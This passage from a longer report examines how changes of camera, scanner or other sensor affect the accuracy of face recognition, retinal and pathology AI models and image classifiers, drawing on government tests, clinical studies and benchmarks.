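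Technology tests have a familiar limit, which is that they use only stored pictures. In Nextgov's *DHS's Biometric Rally Reveals Strong Capabilities Reliant on Camera Configuration*, Arun Vemury, who leads the department's biometrics centre, said that with NIST's tests "you don't realize that cameras are a problem". In a study of demographic differences, for example, NIST (2019) ran 18.27 million stored images of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms. Three of the four collections complied well with standards for taking photographs. The fourth, made up of border-crossing photographs, did not, because officers had little time and could not control the surroundings.

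Vemury's remark is too sweeping if it covers all of NIST's work. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* used video of people who were not cooperating with the camera and found cases in which algorithms could not compensate for poor images. Error rates came close to those for cooperative people only when the images were as good as those from an automated passport gate. A NIST presentation on face recognition at airports also cites the analysis of the 2018 Rally under the heading "The camera matters".

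Companies have responded to the Rally results. Thales, which supplied two of the 2022 systems, changed its camera technology during development after noticing some of the same problems. Vemury reports that camera systems have improved substantially over the years, and says that lighting is often a bigger problem than resolution. Higher resolution, the easiest figure to compare on a data sheet, might therefore have done little for the people whom the Rally systems failed to photograph.

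### A face detector that failed at a kiosk

The later study by Cook and colleagues traced a large number of failures to one component. The team tested two kiosks that were in limited use and nearly ready for wider use with travellers. System A gave its own instructions and used a detector that its manufacturer had not disclosed. System B had an operator, who only started the capture and told people when it had finished. The system used a face detector and an eye detector from OpenCV, a free software library. People download its Python version more than half a million times a day.

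Each of the 624 volunteers used System A and then System B. System A failed to acquire a usable image of two people (0.32%), and System B failed with 44 (7.05%). Both systems failed with one person, only System A failed with one other, and only System B failed with 43, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. Being used second should have helped System B, because people usually get better with practice.

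To find the cause, the team ran three freely available face detectors on photographs from System A. OpenCV's older detector applies a series of simple tests for light and dark areas, a detector from the Dlib library uses the directions of edges, and the third is a neural network that also runs in OpenCV. For comparison, the team also ran them on the volunteers' enrolment photographs, which were good enough for identity documents. The table gives the share of photographs in which each detector failed to find the face.

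| Detector | Enrolment photographs | Photographs from System A |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib | 0.00% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All three detectors did very well on the enrolment photographs. On System A's photographs, the older OpenCV detector's failure rate was 26 times as high, while the neural network still found every face. The two rules in the hypothetical spoof detector diverged in a similar way.

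The result suggests that System B's detector was at fault, but its camera could have caused some failures too, because the team did not run the better detectors on System B's images. The test also used OpenCV's face detector without the eye detector that System B added.

### Who the kiosk failed to photograph

The failures were unevenly distributed. System B failed with 24% of the people who wore a head covering, compared with 5% of the others. For glasses, the rates were 15% and 3%. The team measured skin lightness with a colour meter at both temples and then estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic model:

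ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + β₁ *x*₁ + β₂ *x*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of a failure and each *x* is a characteristic such as age or skin lightness. The model allows a comparison between people who differ in only one characteristic. Cook and colleagues retained only the factors that improved the fit enough, and for System B these were skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age. Once they had included skin lightness, race did not add enough to stay in the model.

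For a person of average age without glasses or a head covering, the predicted failure rate on System B was 0.45% with the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% with the darkest. For the OpenCV detector on System A's images, the rates were 0.28% and 24.34%. According to the published coefficients, a person with the darkest skin who also wore glasses would have failed on System B more than a third of the time. But few volunteers had such extreme combinations, and the model assumes that the effects add up on the logarithmic scale.

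Skin lightness mattered less for Dlib, with predicted failure rates from 0.32% to 5.91%, but the predicted rate rose from 0.02% for the shortest person to 22.80% for the tallest. The last figure has a standard error of 12 percentage points, so it is very uncertain. Still, two detectors that looked equally good on enrolment photographs failed with different people when the photographs came from a kiosk. An airport could not have predicted from an overall failure rate which people would need the manual desk.

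System B failed more often for older people, but age did not affect either detector's failures on System A's images. The higher failure rate among older people may therefore have had another cause, such as the way they used the kiosk.

Cook and colleagues give two possible reasons why earlier tests missed the fault. The developers may have tested the system in controlled conditions, where even the old detector rarely fails. They may also have tested it mostly on people with lighter skin, for whom the failure rate stayed below 1% even at the kiosk. In that case, the average would have looked good even though the system worked much worse for others.

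These results do not isolate the effect of the camera, because the lighting, the pose and what people wore also changed between enrolment and the kiosk. For the enrolment photographs, people took off their glasses and head coverings and faced the camera with a neutral expression in front of a grey background, and a member of staff checked the result. Glasses and head coverings alone could account for a good part of the increase at the kiosk, but not for the association with skin lightness, because the model controls for both. The team suspect that skin lightness matters because of how it interacts with the camera's optics.

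A buyer would encounter all of these changes at once. The remedy in this case was fairly simple, because the neural detector had been available since 2018 or earlier and someone only had to discover that the old detector was failing.

### Phones that made little difference

The department's tests of remote identity checks provide some of the best evidence that changing the sensor can be harmless. In these checks, a person photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software decides whether the two match. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that 1,633 volunteers each took one controlled and one uncontrolled selfie with each of three phones: an Apple iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7.

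Fourteen of the 16 systems had a failure rate below 1% when processing the selfies, and the phone model had hardly any effect. The test also assessed each of the 48 combinations of system and phone. The failure rate was at most 1% in every demographic group for 44 combinations with controlled selfies and 41 with uncontrolled ones. Moving from a controlled to an uncontrolled setting therefore hurt performance slightly more than changing the phone.

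All three phones were recent, expensive models, so switching between them is a much smaller change than going from a passport photograph to a kiosk. Still, the software came from many different companies, and nearly all of it handled the change. A buyer who had tested a system on one phone would usually have been right to expect the same result on the other two.

Documents were harder to process. Only six of the 16 systems failed on fewer than 1% of them, and failures tended to be less common with the iPhone than with the Samsung. The portrait on a card is small, and glare can hide part of it, so focus and exposure may matter more than for a selfie. But many systems had trouble with rotated portraits, a problem that a different camera would not have prevented.

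The same programme also tested whether software could recognise fake documents and spoofed faces. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the phone model affected the document checks and significantly affected spoof detection, including both how often the software rejected genuine users and how often it accepted attacks. Spoof detection was also very sensitive to the sensor in the experiments on fingerprint readers.

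Thresholds were less reliable than image processing in these tests. Each matcher was supposed to accept one stranger in 10,000. On the department's images, four of the 14 matchers accepted strangers at least three times as often as intended, and another five did so about a third as often as intended or less. The report does not attribute this to the phones, and the department had already allowed for differences between datasets. Still, a threshold chosen on one set of images often gave a different error rate on another, as the theory of shifted scores would predict.

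The department repeated the exercise in 2025, with 1,632 volunteers for the matching test, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that taking and processing the selfies once again caused no difficulty. Three of the 16 systems wrongly rejected more than half of genuine users. Some systems had high rejection rates on all three phones, so the phone is very unlikely to be the reason. Yevgeniy Sirotin of the test facility suggested a problem with the systems' configuration or with processing the images.

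Spoof detection remained much less consistent. Of 12 systems that needed no action from the user, only one kept accepted attacks below the department's limit, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. In a related scenario test, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) found that commercial spoof detectors did significantly worse in low light and when software took the picture automatically. Both conditions can occur on a phone that the developer has tested thoroughly, so a list of approved phones would not protect against them.

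### Records from systems in use

Volunteers in a test facility may behave differently from real travellers because they know they are in a test and are not under time pressure. Records from real use avoid this problem, but they seldom show how much the sensor contributed to an error.

The FBI's national fingerprint system went into operation in 1998 and 1999, and human examiners at first checked the matches it proposed. According to the National Research Council, the FBI tracked the system's performance for five years to find a score above which examiners had always confirmed the match. The FBI could then let the system accept about a quarter of the matches without human review.

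The FBI set the threshold using data from routine searches, with no special selection or controls, so it was based on the prints that the system actually received. Police forces used various certified scanners, and a threshold from a laboratory test of one scanner would have had to work for all of them. The FBI avoided this problem by waiting for data from routine searches, but that method is slow and needs many examiners, and few buyers of a door lock could copy it.

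The FBI's analysis does not show how many errors came from scanners. It covered only the candidates that the system proposed, so if a poor print kept the right person off that list, the examiners never saw the missed match. The analysis also treated the examiners' decisions as correct. If examiners sometimes confirmed a wrong candidate with a high score, applying the threshold would have repeated their mistake.

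The US Army had a worse experience with equipment it had not fully tested. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers used rugged laptops with attached sensors to record the fingerprints, faces and irises of people they encountered. The Army needed hundreds of the devices quickly and skipped the usual acceptance tests. The National Research Council reports that the FBI then could not use the fingerprints, because the designers had not planned to send them to the FBI's system. The Army later tested the devices formally and changed them, and they eventually met most of the FBI's requirements for image quality and data format. The sensors may have contributed to the problem, but so may the data format, which would not be an error of perception.

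A large gap between laboratory and field can also appear without any obvious change of sensor. *Biometric identification devices*, a 1997 conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a device that performed more than ten times worse in the field than laboratory tests had predicted. Sandia had tested such devices for over 15 years. The search for an explanation found many possible causes, and the paper stresses human behaviour and the differences between controlled experiments and real installations. Most users thought the device worked adequately, so their opinions did not reveal the problem.

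Although the device is long out of date, the case shows that performance can deteriorate tenfold while the device apparently stays the same. A similar deterioration after a change of device therefore does not prove that the new sensor caused it.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security published performance figures for its own use of face recognition. Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems* reports that the technology worked more than 99% of the time on average in fully operational systems, such as identity checks at airports and borders. Much of the evidence came from volunteers rather than from records of the systems in use. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* states that the department tested the most significant uses at the Maryland Test Facility.

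Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security ran a scenario test of the airport checkpoint machines in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. Taking the picture and matching it each succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the results did not vary significantly with age, gender, race or skin tone. Results for some of the department's other systems did vary, and MeriTalk reports differences between volunteers with lighter and darker skin across the eight uses that the department tested.

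These results for complete systems are encouraging, and they show that System B's failures are avoidable. But they are averages that do not separate errors by sensor. A 99% success rate would still leave 10,000 failures among a million travellers, and if one badly placed camera caused a large share of them, the average would not show it.

### Errors that leave no trace

An operator usually knows how many people the system rejected, but not how many of them were impostors. Let π be the share of impostors among the people whose samples the system compares. The share of rejections in the records is then

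*R* = (1 − π) × FNMR + π × (1 − FMR)

where FNMR and FMR are the false non-match and false match rates. Suppose that a door rejects 3% of attempts and that its FMR is 0.1%. If there are no impostors, the FNMR is 3%. If 1% of attempts come from impostors, it is about 2%, and if 2% do, it is about 1%. The same records therefore fit three quite different readers.

A sudden change is easier to interpret. If rejections rise from 3% to 5% in the week after the company installs a new reader, and the same people use the door, the FNMR has probably risen by about two percentage points, regardless of the share of impostors. The operator has reason to suspect the reader, though cold weather that dries people's fingers could have the same effect. Comparing two doors is less reliable, because one may lead to an office and the other to a workshop where people damage their fingertips.

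False matches are far harder to see. Suppose that 1% of attempts come from impostors and that a new reader increases the FMR tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The share of attempts rejected falls by only 0.009 percentage points, or nine in every 100,000 attempts, which no operator would notice among the daily fluctuations.

Records that list only comparisons also leave out people from whom a system obtains no sample. System B failed to capture usable images of 44 of 624 volunteers. If a perfect matcher had then recognised the other 580, such a record would have shown no errors, even though 7% of the volunteers would have needed help from staff. People with head coverings would have been underrepresented in the stored images, because the kiosk failed with about a quarter of them.

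Cook and colleagues did not test the three detectors on System B's images because a collection without the people on whom a detector failed makes that detector look better than it is. A company that retrained its software on images from its own kiosks would have the same problem, because however many images it collected, they would include few of the people it most needed.

An operator can fill some of these gaps by watching people use the system. The National Research Council describes how Walt Disney World tests new finger and hand scanners with visitors at its theme parks and often films them. The video may show, for example, that someone enrolled with one finger and later presented another, which would look the same as a false non-match in the scanner's records.

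## Medical images sorted by the camera or scanner that took them

Hospitals keep images for years, usually with a record of the device that took each one and often with a diagnosis. A researcher can train a model on images from one device and test it on images from another, without recruiting volunteers or buying a second machine. The test may cover thousands of patients, and the diagnoses let the researcher count the cases the model missed.

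*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) covers fourteen combinations of dataset, task and devices, and performance fell in eleven. On average, the drop was largest for magnetic resonance imaging, moderate for X-rays and smallest for computed tomography, perhaps because machine settings affect some kinds of image more than others.

Hospitals don't assign patients to devices at random, so in this design a difference between patients can look like a difference between devices. Suppose a network finds 95% of large haemorrhages in the eye and 60% of small ones, whichever camera took the picture. If 70% of the haemorrhages photographed with the first camera are large, but only 30% of those photographed with the second, the detection rate is 84.5% for the first camera and 70.5% for the second, even though the camera has no effect. More advanced cases among the patients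 photographed with the second camera could just as easily hide a real loss. Researchers can compare haemorrhages of similar size if somebody recorded the size, but they can't correct for unrecorded differences.

### Canon and Nikon photographs from São Paulo

Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, used retinal photographs of 8,524 patients from three outpatient clinics in São Paulo. About 65% of the images came from a Canon CR-2 and the rest from a cheaper Nikon NF5050. Tang took an existing foundation model, trained on 75,000 retinal photographs, and left it unchanged, or "frozen". The model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier learns from the Canon images which numbers go with a disease.

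Tang used only Canon images to choose the settings, then tested the classifiers on 2,191 other Canon images and 5,639 Nikon images. Twelve tasks, four image resolutions and five kinds of classifier gave 240 comparisons between the cameras.

For the eleven tasks that are yes-or-no questions, Tang reports the AUC, which is the chance that an image with the disease scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table shows some results for the classifier and resolution that did best on Canon validation images, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

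| Task | AUC on Canon | AUC on Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.940 (0.916–0.963) | 0.946 (0.932–0.957) |
| Macular oedema | 0.952 (0.928–0.975) | 0.952 (0.931–0.965) |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 (0.961–0.987) | 0.909 (0.857–0.948) |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.864 (0.809–0.909) | 0.690 (0.635–0.745) |
| Haemorrhage | 0.804 (0.670–0.891) | 0.569 (0.451–0.716) |

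A clinic that had tested the classifier only on diabetic retinopathy would have concluded that the change of camera was harmless, even though the new camera left the classifier little better than chance at detecting haemorrhage.

The intervals for haemorrhage are wide, though, and they overlap, contrary to a figure caption in the paper. The overlap doesn't rule out a real loss, which a rough calculation from the two intervals puts between 0.06 and 0.41. The loss also depended on the classifier. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) fell only from 0.785 to 0.749 at the lowest resolution. The result for hypertensive retinopathy (retinal damage from high blood pressure) is firmer, because the intervals are well apart and the AUC was lower on the Nikon with all five classifiers at all four resolutions.

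The twelfth task was to grade diabetic retinopathy in five stages. Here the measure is agreement with the specialists' grades (1 is perfect), and large disagreements count more than small ones. At a resolution of 392 by 392 pixels, two classifiers that received the same numbers from the same frozen model moved in opposite directions:

| Classifier | Agreement on Canon | Agreement on Nikon |
|---|---|---|
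| Gradient boosting | 0.692 (0.615–0.765) | 0.527 (0.478–0.577) |
| Support vector machine | 0.635 (0.549–0.725) | 0.705 (0.657–0.752) |

Gradient boosting also got worse at the other three resolutions, while the support vector machine got better at all three. A developer with only Canon images would have chosen gradient boosting because of its small and uncertain lead, but it was clearly the worse of the two on the Nikon. The hypothetical spoof detector with independent texture and contrast had the same problem.

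It is less certain that the camera caused these changes. Specialists had judged 18.6% of the Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of the Canon images. Nearly all of the difference came from the image field, which was inadequate in 15.8% of Nikon images and 4.8% of Canon images, while focus was slightly better on the Nikon. A photograph that misses part of the retina may not show the haemorrhage. The camera could cause an inadequate field, but so could its operator or the patient's pupils.

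Tang concedes that the data can't separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality. The paper also doesn't report which clinics used which camera, so patients and staff may have differed too. The retinal experiment by D'Amour and colleagues had a similar weakness with its fifth camera type. Differences between patients might even explain some of the improvements. With logistic regression, for example, the AUC for macular oedema rose from 0.913 to 0.987 at 392 pixels, which could simply mean that the Nikon patients had more obvious oedema.

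Confounding is much less of a problem for the comparison between classifiers. Gradient boosting and the support vector machine graded the same Nikon photographs of the same patients, so neither image quality nor the clinic can explain by itself why one got better and the other worse. Results on the Canon photographs did not show which classifier would better handle the change of camera and whatever else changed with it. But the experiment covers only one pair of cameras, and only the switch from Canon to Nikon.

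### A retinal scanner and a network in two stages

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) deals with a change of device by dividing the model in two. The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional pictures of the retina built from reflected near-infrared light. A first network turns each scan into a map with 15 classes, covering normal tissue, signs of disease and image defects. A second network receives only this map and recommends how urgently to treat the patient.

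The two stages need different training data. For the first, people outlined the tissue by hand in only about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans from a Topcon device. For the second, the team used maps of 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and the patients' diagnoses.

The system made the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scan. A single network that went straight from the raw scan to the referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so accuracy on the original device was no reason to prefer either design.

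In the notation *x* = *g*ₛ(*z*), the first network tries to recover the tissue *z* from the image *x*, and only this step depends on the sensor *s*. De Fauw and colleagues therefore had to retrain only this network for the Spectralis, another manufacturer's scanner, whose images look very different. Retraining it takes new outlines of tissue, but not thousands of new diagnoses. They report that the system maintained its referral accuracy when it worked from tissue maps of Spectralis scans.

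That test had only 116 patients, so an error rate of 5.5% would mean about six wrong referrals. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The Spectralis patients came from the same London eye hospital as the others, which removes some differences between sites, but they were different people.

A two-stage design also has drawbacks. The second network can't use anything that the map leaves out, and it inherits the first network's mistakes. The hospital also has to know that the device has changed and obtain scans from it. Still, De Fauw and colleagues retrained the part that receives the raw image and kept the rest. In Tang's experiment that part stayed frozen, as it usually does in digital pathology.

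### The same glass slides on several scanners

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue on glass slides, which a scanner photographs under magnification. A laboratory can scan the same slide with a second scanner, which removes the differences between patients that complicate the retinal studies.

Early work on the problem mostly lacked paired images of the same tissue from different scanners. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, used 200 breast cancer cases and four scanners to test software that finds dividing cells. The F1 score combines the share of dividing cells that the software finds with the share of its findings that are correct, with 1 being perfect. It averaged 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. However, Ryu,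 Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCORPION* that this dataset doesn't contain the same tissue on different scanners, so the cases changed along with the scanner.

Ryu and colleagues show that comparing unpaired images can also hide a scanner's effect. They scanned 48 slides on five machines and cut out 480 matching regions. When they plotted the colours of all the images together, the five scanners overlapped so much that there seemed to be no major difference between them. When they compared each image with a reference scanner's image of the same region, most of the scanners formed separate groups, because the variation between pieces of tissue no longer hid the variation between machines.

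In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) at Lunit, a South Korean company, measured how changing the scanner affects a prediction. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners from five manufacturers and built classifiers on top of five frozen foundation models. Each classifier predicted from the image alone whether the tumour carried a mutation in the EGFR gene. The team trained the classifiers on slides from two public collections and tested them on 224 of its own specimens.

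For each specimen, the team divided the standard deviation of the classifier's six outputs, one per scanner, by the absolute value of their mean. They averaged this ratio over all specimens to measure the variation between scanners, where 0 would mean the scanner made no difference.

| Foundation model | AUC | Variation between scanners | AUC after extra training | Variation after extra training |
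|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.835 | 0.215 |
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.768 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.744 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.758 | 0.206 |
| Gigapath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.770 | 0.414 |

The outputs are on a logarithmic scale, on which 0 normally corresponds to a probability of 50%. If a specimen's outputs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the ratio is 0.4, and the probability of a mutation could easily be 77% on one scanner and 94% on another. The patient would get the same answer from both scanners at a threshold of 50%, but different answers at 85%. The ratio measures how much the predictions vary, but not how many patients would be treated differently. It also becomes very large for specimens whose average is close to 0.

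Carloni and colleagues also plotted each model's image features in two dimensions. Only UNI's plot showed no grouping by scanner, yet UNI's predictions varied more than those of two models whose plots showed grouping. Such a plot is therefore a poor substitute for comparing a model's predictions on the same slides.

The extra training in the last two columns uses 54 other specimens, scanned on all the machines. It teaches a small additional network to give similar results for the same specimen on different scanners. When all the test scanners had supplied training data, the variation fell by 8% to 69%, depending on the foundation model. With only three kinds of scanner in the extra training, the variation over all six still fell by 27%. Two similar scanners from Leica helped least, so the number of devices matters less if they resemble each other.

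### Stable rankings and moving probabilities

For *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital. Each slide was scanned on five machines, two of which were the same Hamamatsu model. They tested 14 image encoders, 13 of them made for pathology. For each encoder, they trained classifiers on a public collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three routine markers, and repeated the training ten times with different splits of the data.

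The AUC stayed largely the same from scanner to scanner, but the predicted probabilities changed, and how well they matched the actual frequency of a finding depended on the scanner. The problem was not reliably smaller in models that were larger, newer or trained on more data. Models trained on images together with text seemed more robust, but they were not among the most accurate.

Both results can be true at once. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that for one model, H-Optimus-0, a change of scanner looks like a nearly constant displacement of all the image features. Call that displacement *d*. A linear classifier with weights *w* gives an image with features *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, and on the new scanner the score becomes

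*w*·(*x* + *d*) + *b* = (*w*·*x* + *b*) + *w*·*d*

Every score moves by the same amount, *w*·*d*, so the AUC stays the same, as the equal error rate did for the fingerprint reader that lowered every score. But if *w*·*d* is 0.8, a patient with a predicted probability of 50% now gets 69%, and a hospital that orders further tests above 60% will order many more. The shift also depends on *w*, which is different for every task and every newly trained classifier, so measuring the shift in one task does little to predict it in another.

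This is a simplification, because Thiringer and colleagues found that for most encoders a change of scanner also distorts the distances between slides.

The team had planned to use a filter that discards blurred parts of a slide, but they left it out of the test because, for some slides, the amount it discarded varied greatly between scanners. In a hospital, such a filter would, without warning, give the model different parts of the same tumour depending on the scanner.

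### Scanners that did little harm

Some models work about equally well across scanners. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, a network outlined tumours in images of the same cases from five scanners. Its average overlap with the correct outline was between 82.9% and 84.6%, depending on the scanner. The differences may have been small because a tumour's outline is a coarse feature that a person can see in images from any of these scanners, whereas a gene mutation has to be inferred from subtle traces.

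In one experiment in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that some models were robust to a change of scanner and others were sensitive to it. They used eight slides for each of 14 diagnoses, all types of sarcoma or tumours that resemble them, and scanned every slide on three machines. For each of seven models, they trained one classifier per scanner and tested all three on other slides from an Aperio scanner. Accuracy stayed high for TITAN and UNI-v2 whichever scanner had supplied the training images. It dropped noticeably for four others when the training and test images came from different scanners, including Virchow, which the paper's summary lists among the robust models.

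UNI-v2 did well even though its features within each diagnosis formed three groups, one for each scanner. A model's features can evidently differ by scanner without affecting the diagnosis, so such differences do not prove that errors will follow.

The same study also shows how easily errors caused by a laboratory's staining could be blamed on the scanner. Chai and colleagues trained the models on slides from one hospital and tested them on slides stained at 74 other institutions, all scanned on Aperio machines. Averaged over the diagnoses, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.2% for UNI-v2 and from 82.1% to 46.6% for an older type of network. If the other institutions had also used different scanners, sorting the images by scanner would have shown a similar or larger drop, and it would have been impossible to tell how much of it came from the stain.

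Many results on robustness in pathology combine the effects of scanners with those of other differences. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) reports weaknesses in all 20 models it covers, but it compares medical centres, which differ in both laboratory procedures and scanners.

A scanner can also be difficult for networks trained on its images. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), every network that outlined tumours did worst on the same scanner, although all of them had trained on images from it. More varied training data alone would probably not have solved the problem, because something about the scanner's images made the task harder.

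Training a model to ignore the scanner can have side effects. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes extra training for seven foundation models with matching images from five scanners and ten staining methods. Each model then had to match an image of a piece of tissue to the image of the same piece among 256 candidates from another scanner. The test used combinations of scanner and stain left out of the training. The success rate, which had been between 75% and 98%, rose to more than 99% for every model. But the predicted probabilities became less well calibrated for four of the seven models, and accuracy on one set of tumour images fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five percentage points on average.

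Those images come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from more than 140 institutions. The code for a slide's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model could identify the cancer just by recognising the source. The lost five points of accuracy may therefore have come from recognising the source, or the extra training may have removed useful information about the tumour. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

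## Benchmarks that vary the camera, lidar or microphone

Some benchmarks, which are public test sets with known answers, extend the approach of the paired fingerprint captures and the rescanned slides to photographs, sounds and street scenes. Their designers keep the scene fixed and change only the sensor, its settings or its position. A photograph on a screen stays the same between captures, whereas a finger can dry out or press too hard.

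Most robustness tests use software to blur, darken or add noise to finished images, as in the widely used collection ImageNet-C, which costs less than recording with different sensors. In the notation *x* = *g*ₛ(*z*), the model receives *h*(*g*_A(*z*)), where *h* is the edit, and no edit can restore what sensor A did not record.

Suppose two patches of a bright wall send the sensor 1.2 and 1.5 times the maximum light it can register. The camera stores the maximum value, 255, for both. If software then halves the brightness, both patches become 128, and the difference between them is still lost. If the exposure time had been halved instead, a camera whose values are proportional to the light would have stored about 153 and 191.

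### Photographs of a screen

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-ES by displaying 2,000 pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographing them. The pictures belong to 200 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The team switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used all 27 combinations of three values per setting and also took five shots with automatic exposure. Including the shots of the development pictures, the benchmark has 202,000 photographs.

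The table gives the accuracy of some of the classifiers in per cent. The last column uses the manual setting that worked best for each model.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 94.3 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 92.7 |
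| DINOv2-b | 93.6 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 92.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

These models scored within nine percentage points of each other on the original pictures, but the gap between the best and worst grew to 52 points with automatic exposure. DINOv2-g did best and ResNet-50 worst in both cases, so results on the originals were some guide to results with automatic exposure. However, SwinV2-B was almost four points ahead of EfficientNet-B3 on the originals and slightly behind it with automatic exposure, and OpenCLIP-b went from slightly ahead of DINOv2-b to eight points behind it.

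People would have had difficulty predicting the models' accuracy by looking at the photographs. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 was right 79.0% of the time on photographs from its best settings and 4.5% on those from its worst. Some photographs from good settings were so pale that a person would have trouble recognising the subject, while some from bad settings were easier for people to interpret. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, which may be why it suited most of the models poorly. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting.

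The benchmark also shows that preparing a model for digital edits may not prepare it for real captures. Baek and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on edited pictures. Adding two strong editing methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, to simple colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES went from 50.4% to 49.1%. The small loss on ImageNet-ES may be chance, but the gain on ImageNet-C did not carry over.

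Real photographs worked better. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs from the development part of ImageNet-ES raised accuracy on the test part from 49.6% to 55.8%, without any edits to colour. However, these photographs came from the same camera and screen as the test photographs. ImageNet-ES varies the settings of one camera, so it can't be used to test whether the gain would hold with a different camera.

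### The same pictures in print

A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps. For a second benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, Baek, Han and colleagues printed the 1,000 test pictures on banners and photographed them under six lighting conditions (*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, 2025). Under each condition, they photographed each picture at the same 27 manual settings and again took five shots with automatic exposure, for a total of 192,000 photographs.

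They also tested Lens, which adapts the camera during use. It photographs a scene with several settings, runs the model on each photograph and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 model configurations. These configurations averaged 90.7% on the original pictures.

| How the exposure was chosen | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
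| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One manual setting for everything, chosen afterwards | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best manual setting for each photograph and model, chosen afterwards | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Automatic exposure did worse than a random manual setting on the screen but much better on the prints. An engineer who saw only the screen results would have had good reason to switch automatic exposure off, which would have lost 13 points on the prints. The results differed partly because short exposures suited the bright screen but often captured too little light from the prints.

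Digital edits can still help a tester decide which pictures to photograph first. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited the same 1,000 pictures in 18 ways and ranked them by the probability a model still assigned to the right answer. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the riskiest fifth of the pictures contained 67% of the failures on the screen and 45% of those on the prints, under mild capture conditions. A random fifth would contain about 20%. Ranking the pictures by the model's confidence on the unedited versions found 58% and 36%, so the edits improved the ranking modestly. Measuring the error rate would still require taking the photographs.

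### One benchmark rebuilt in four ways

On both benchmarks, Lens was about 26 points more accurate than automatic exposure. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) examined whether this advantage would hold if someone else took the photographs.

They picked 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, printed them and photographed them in a dark room under five levels of light, with the same 27 manual settings as before. The full procedure behind ImageNet-ES-Diverse is not public, so they reconstructed it from the published description and the sizes of the released images. The first set-up, with a small picture in the middle of a white page, was meant to resemble the original. In the second they zoomed in, in the third they printed the picture larger, and in the fourth they did both.

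| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best manual setting for each photograph and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.43 | 49.03 | 74.58 |
| Small print | 53.89 | 52.33 | 79.17 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.94 | 59.50 | 81.33 |
| Large print | 86.31 | 85.08 | 94.67 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.61 | 87.00 | 95.75 |

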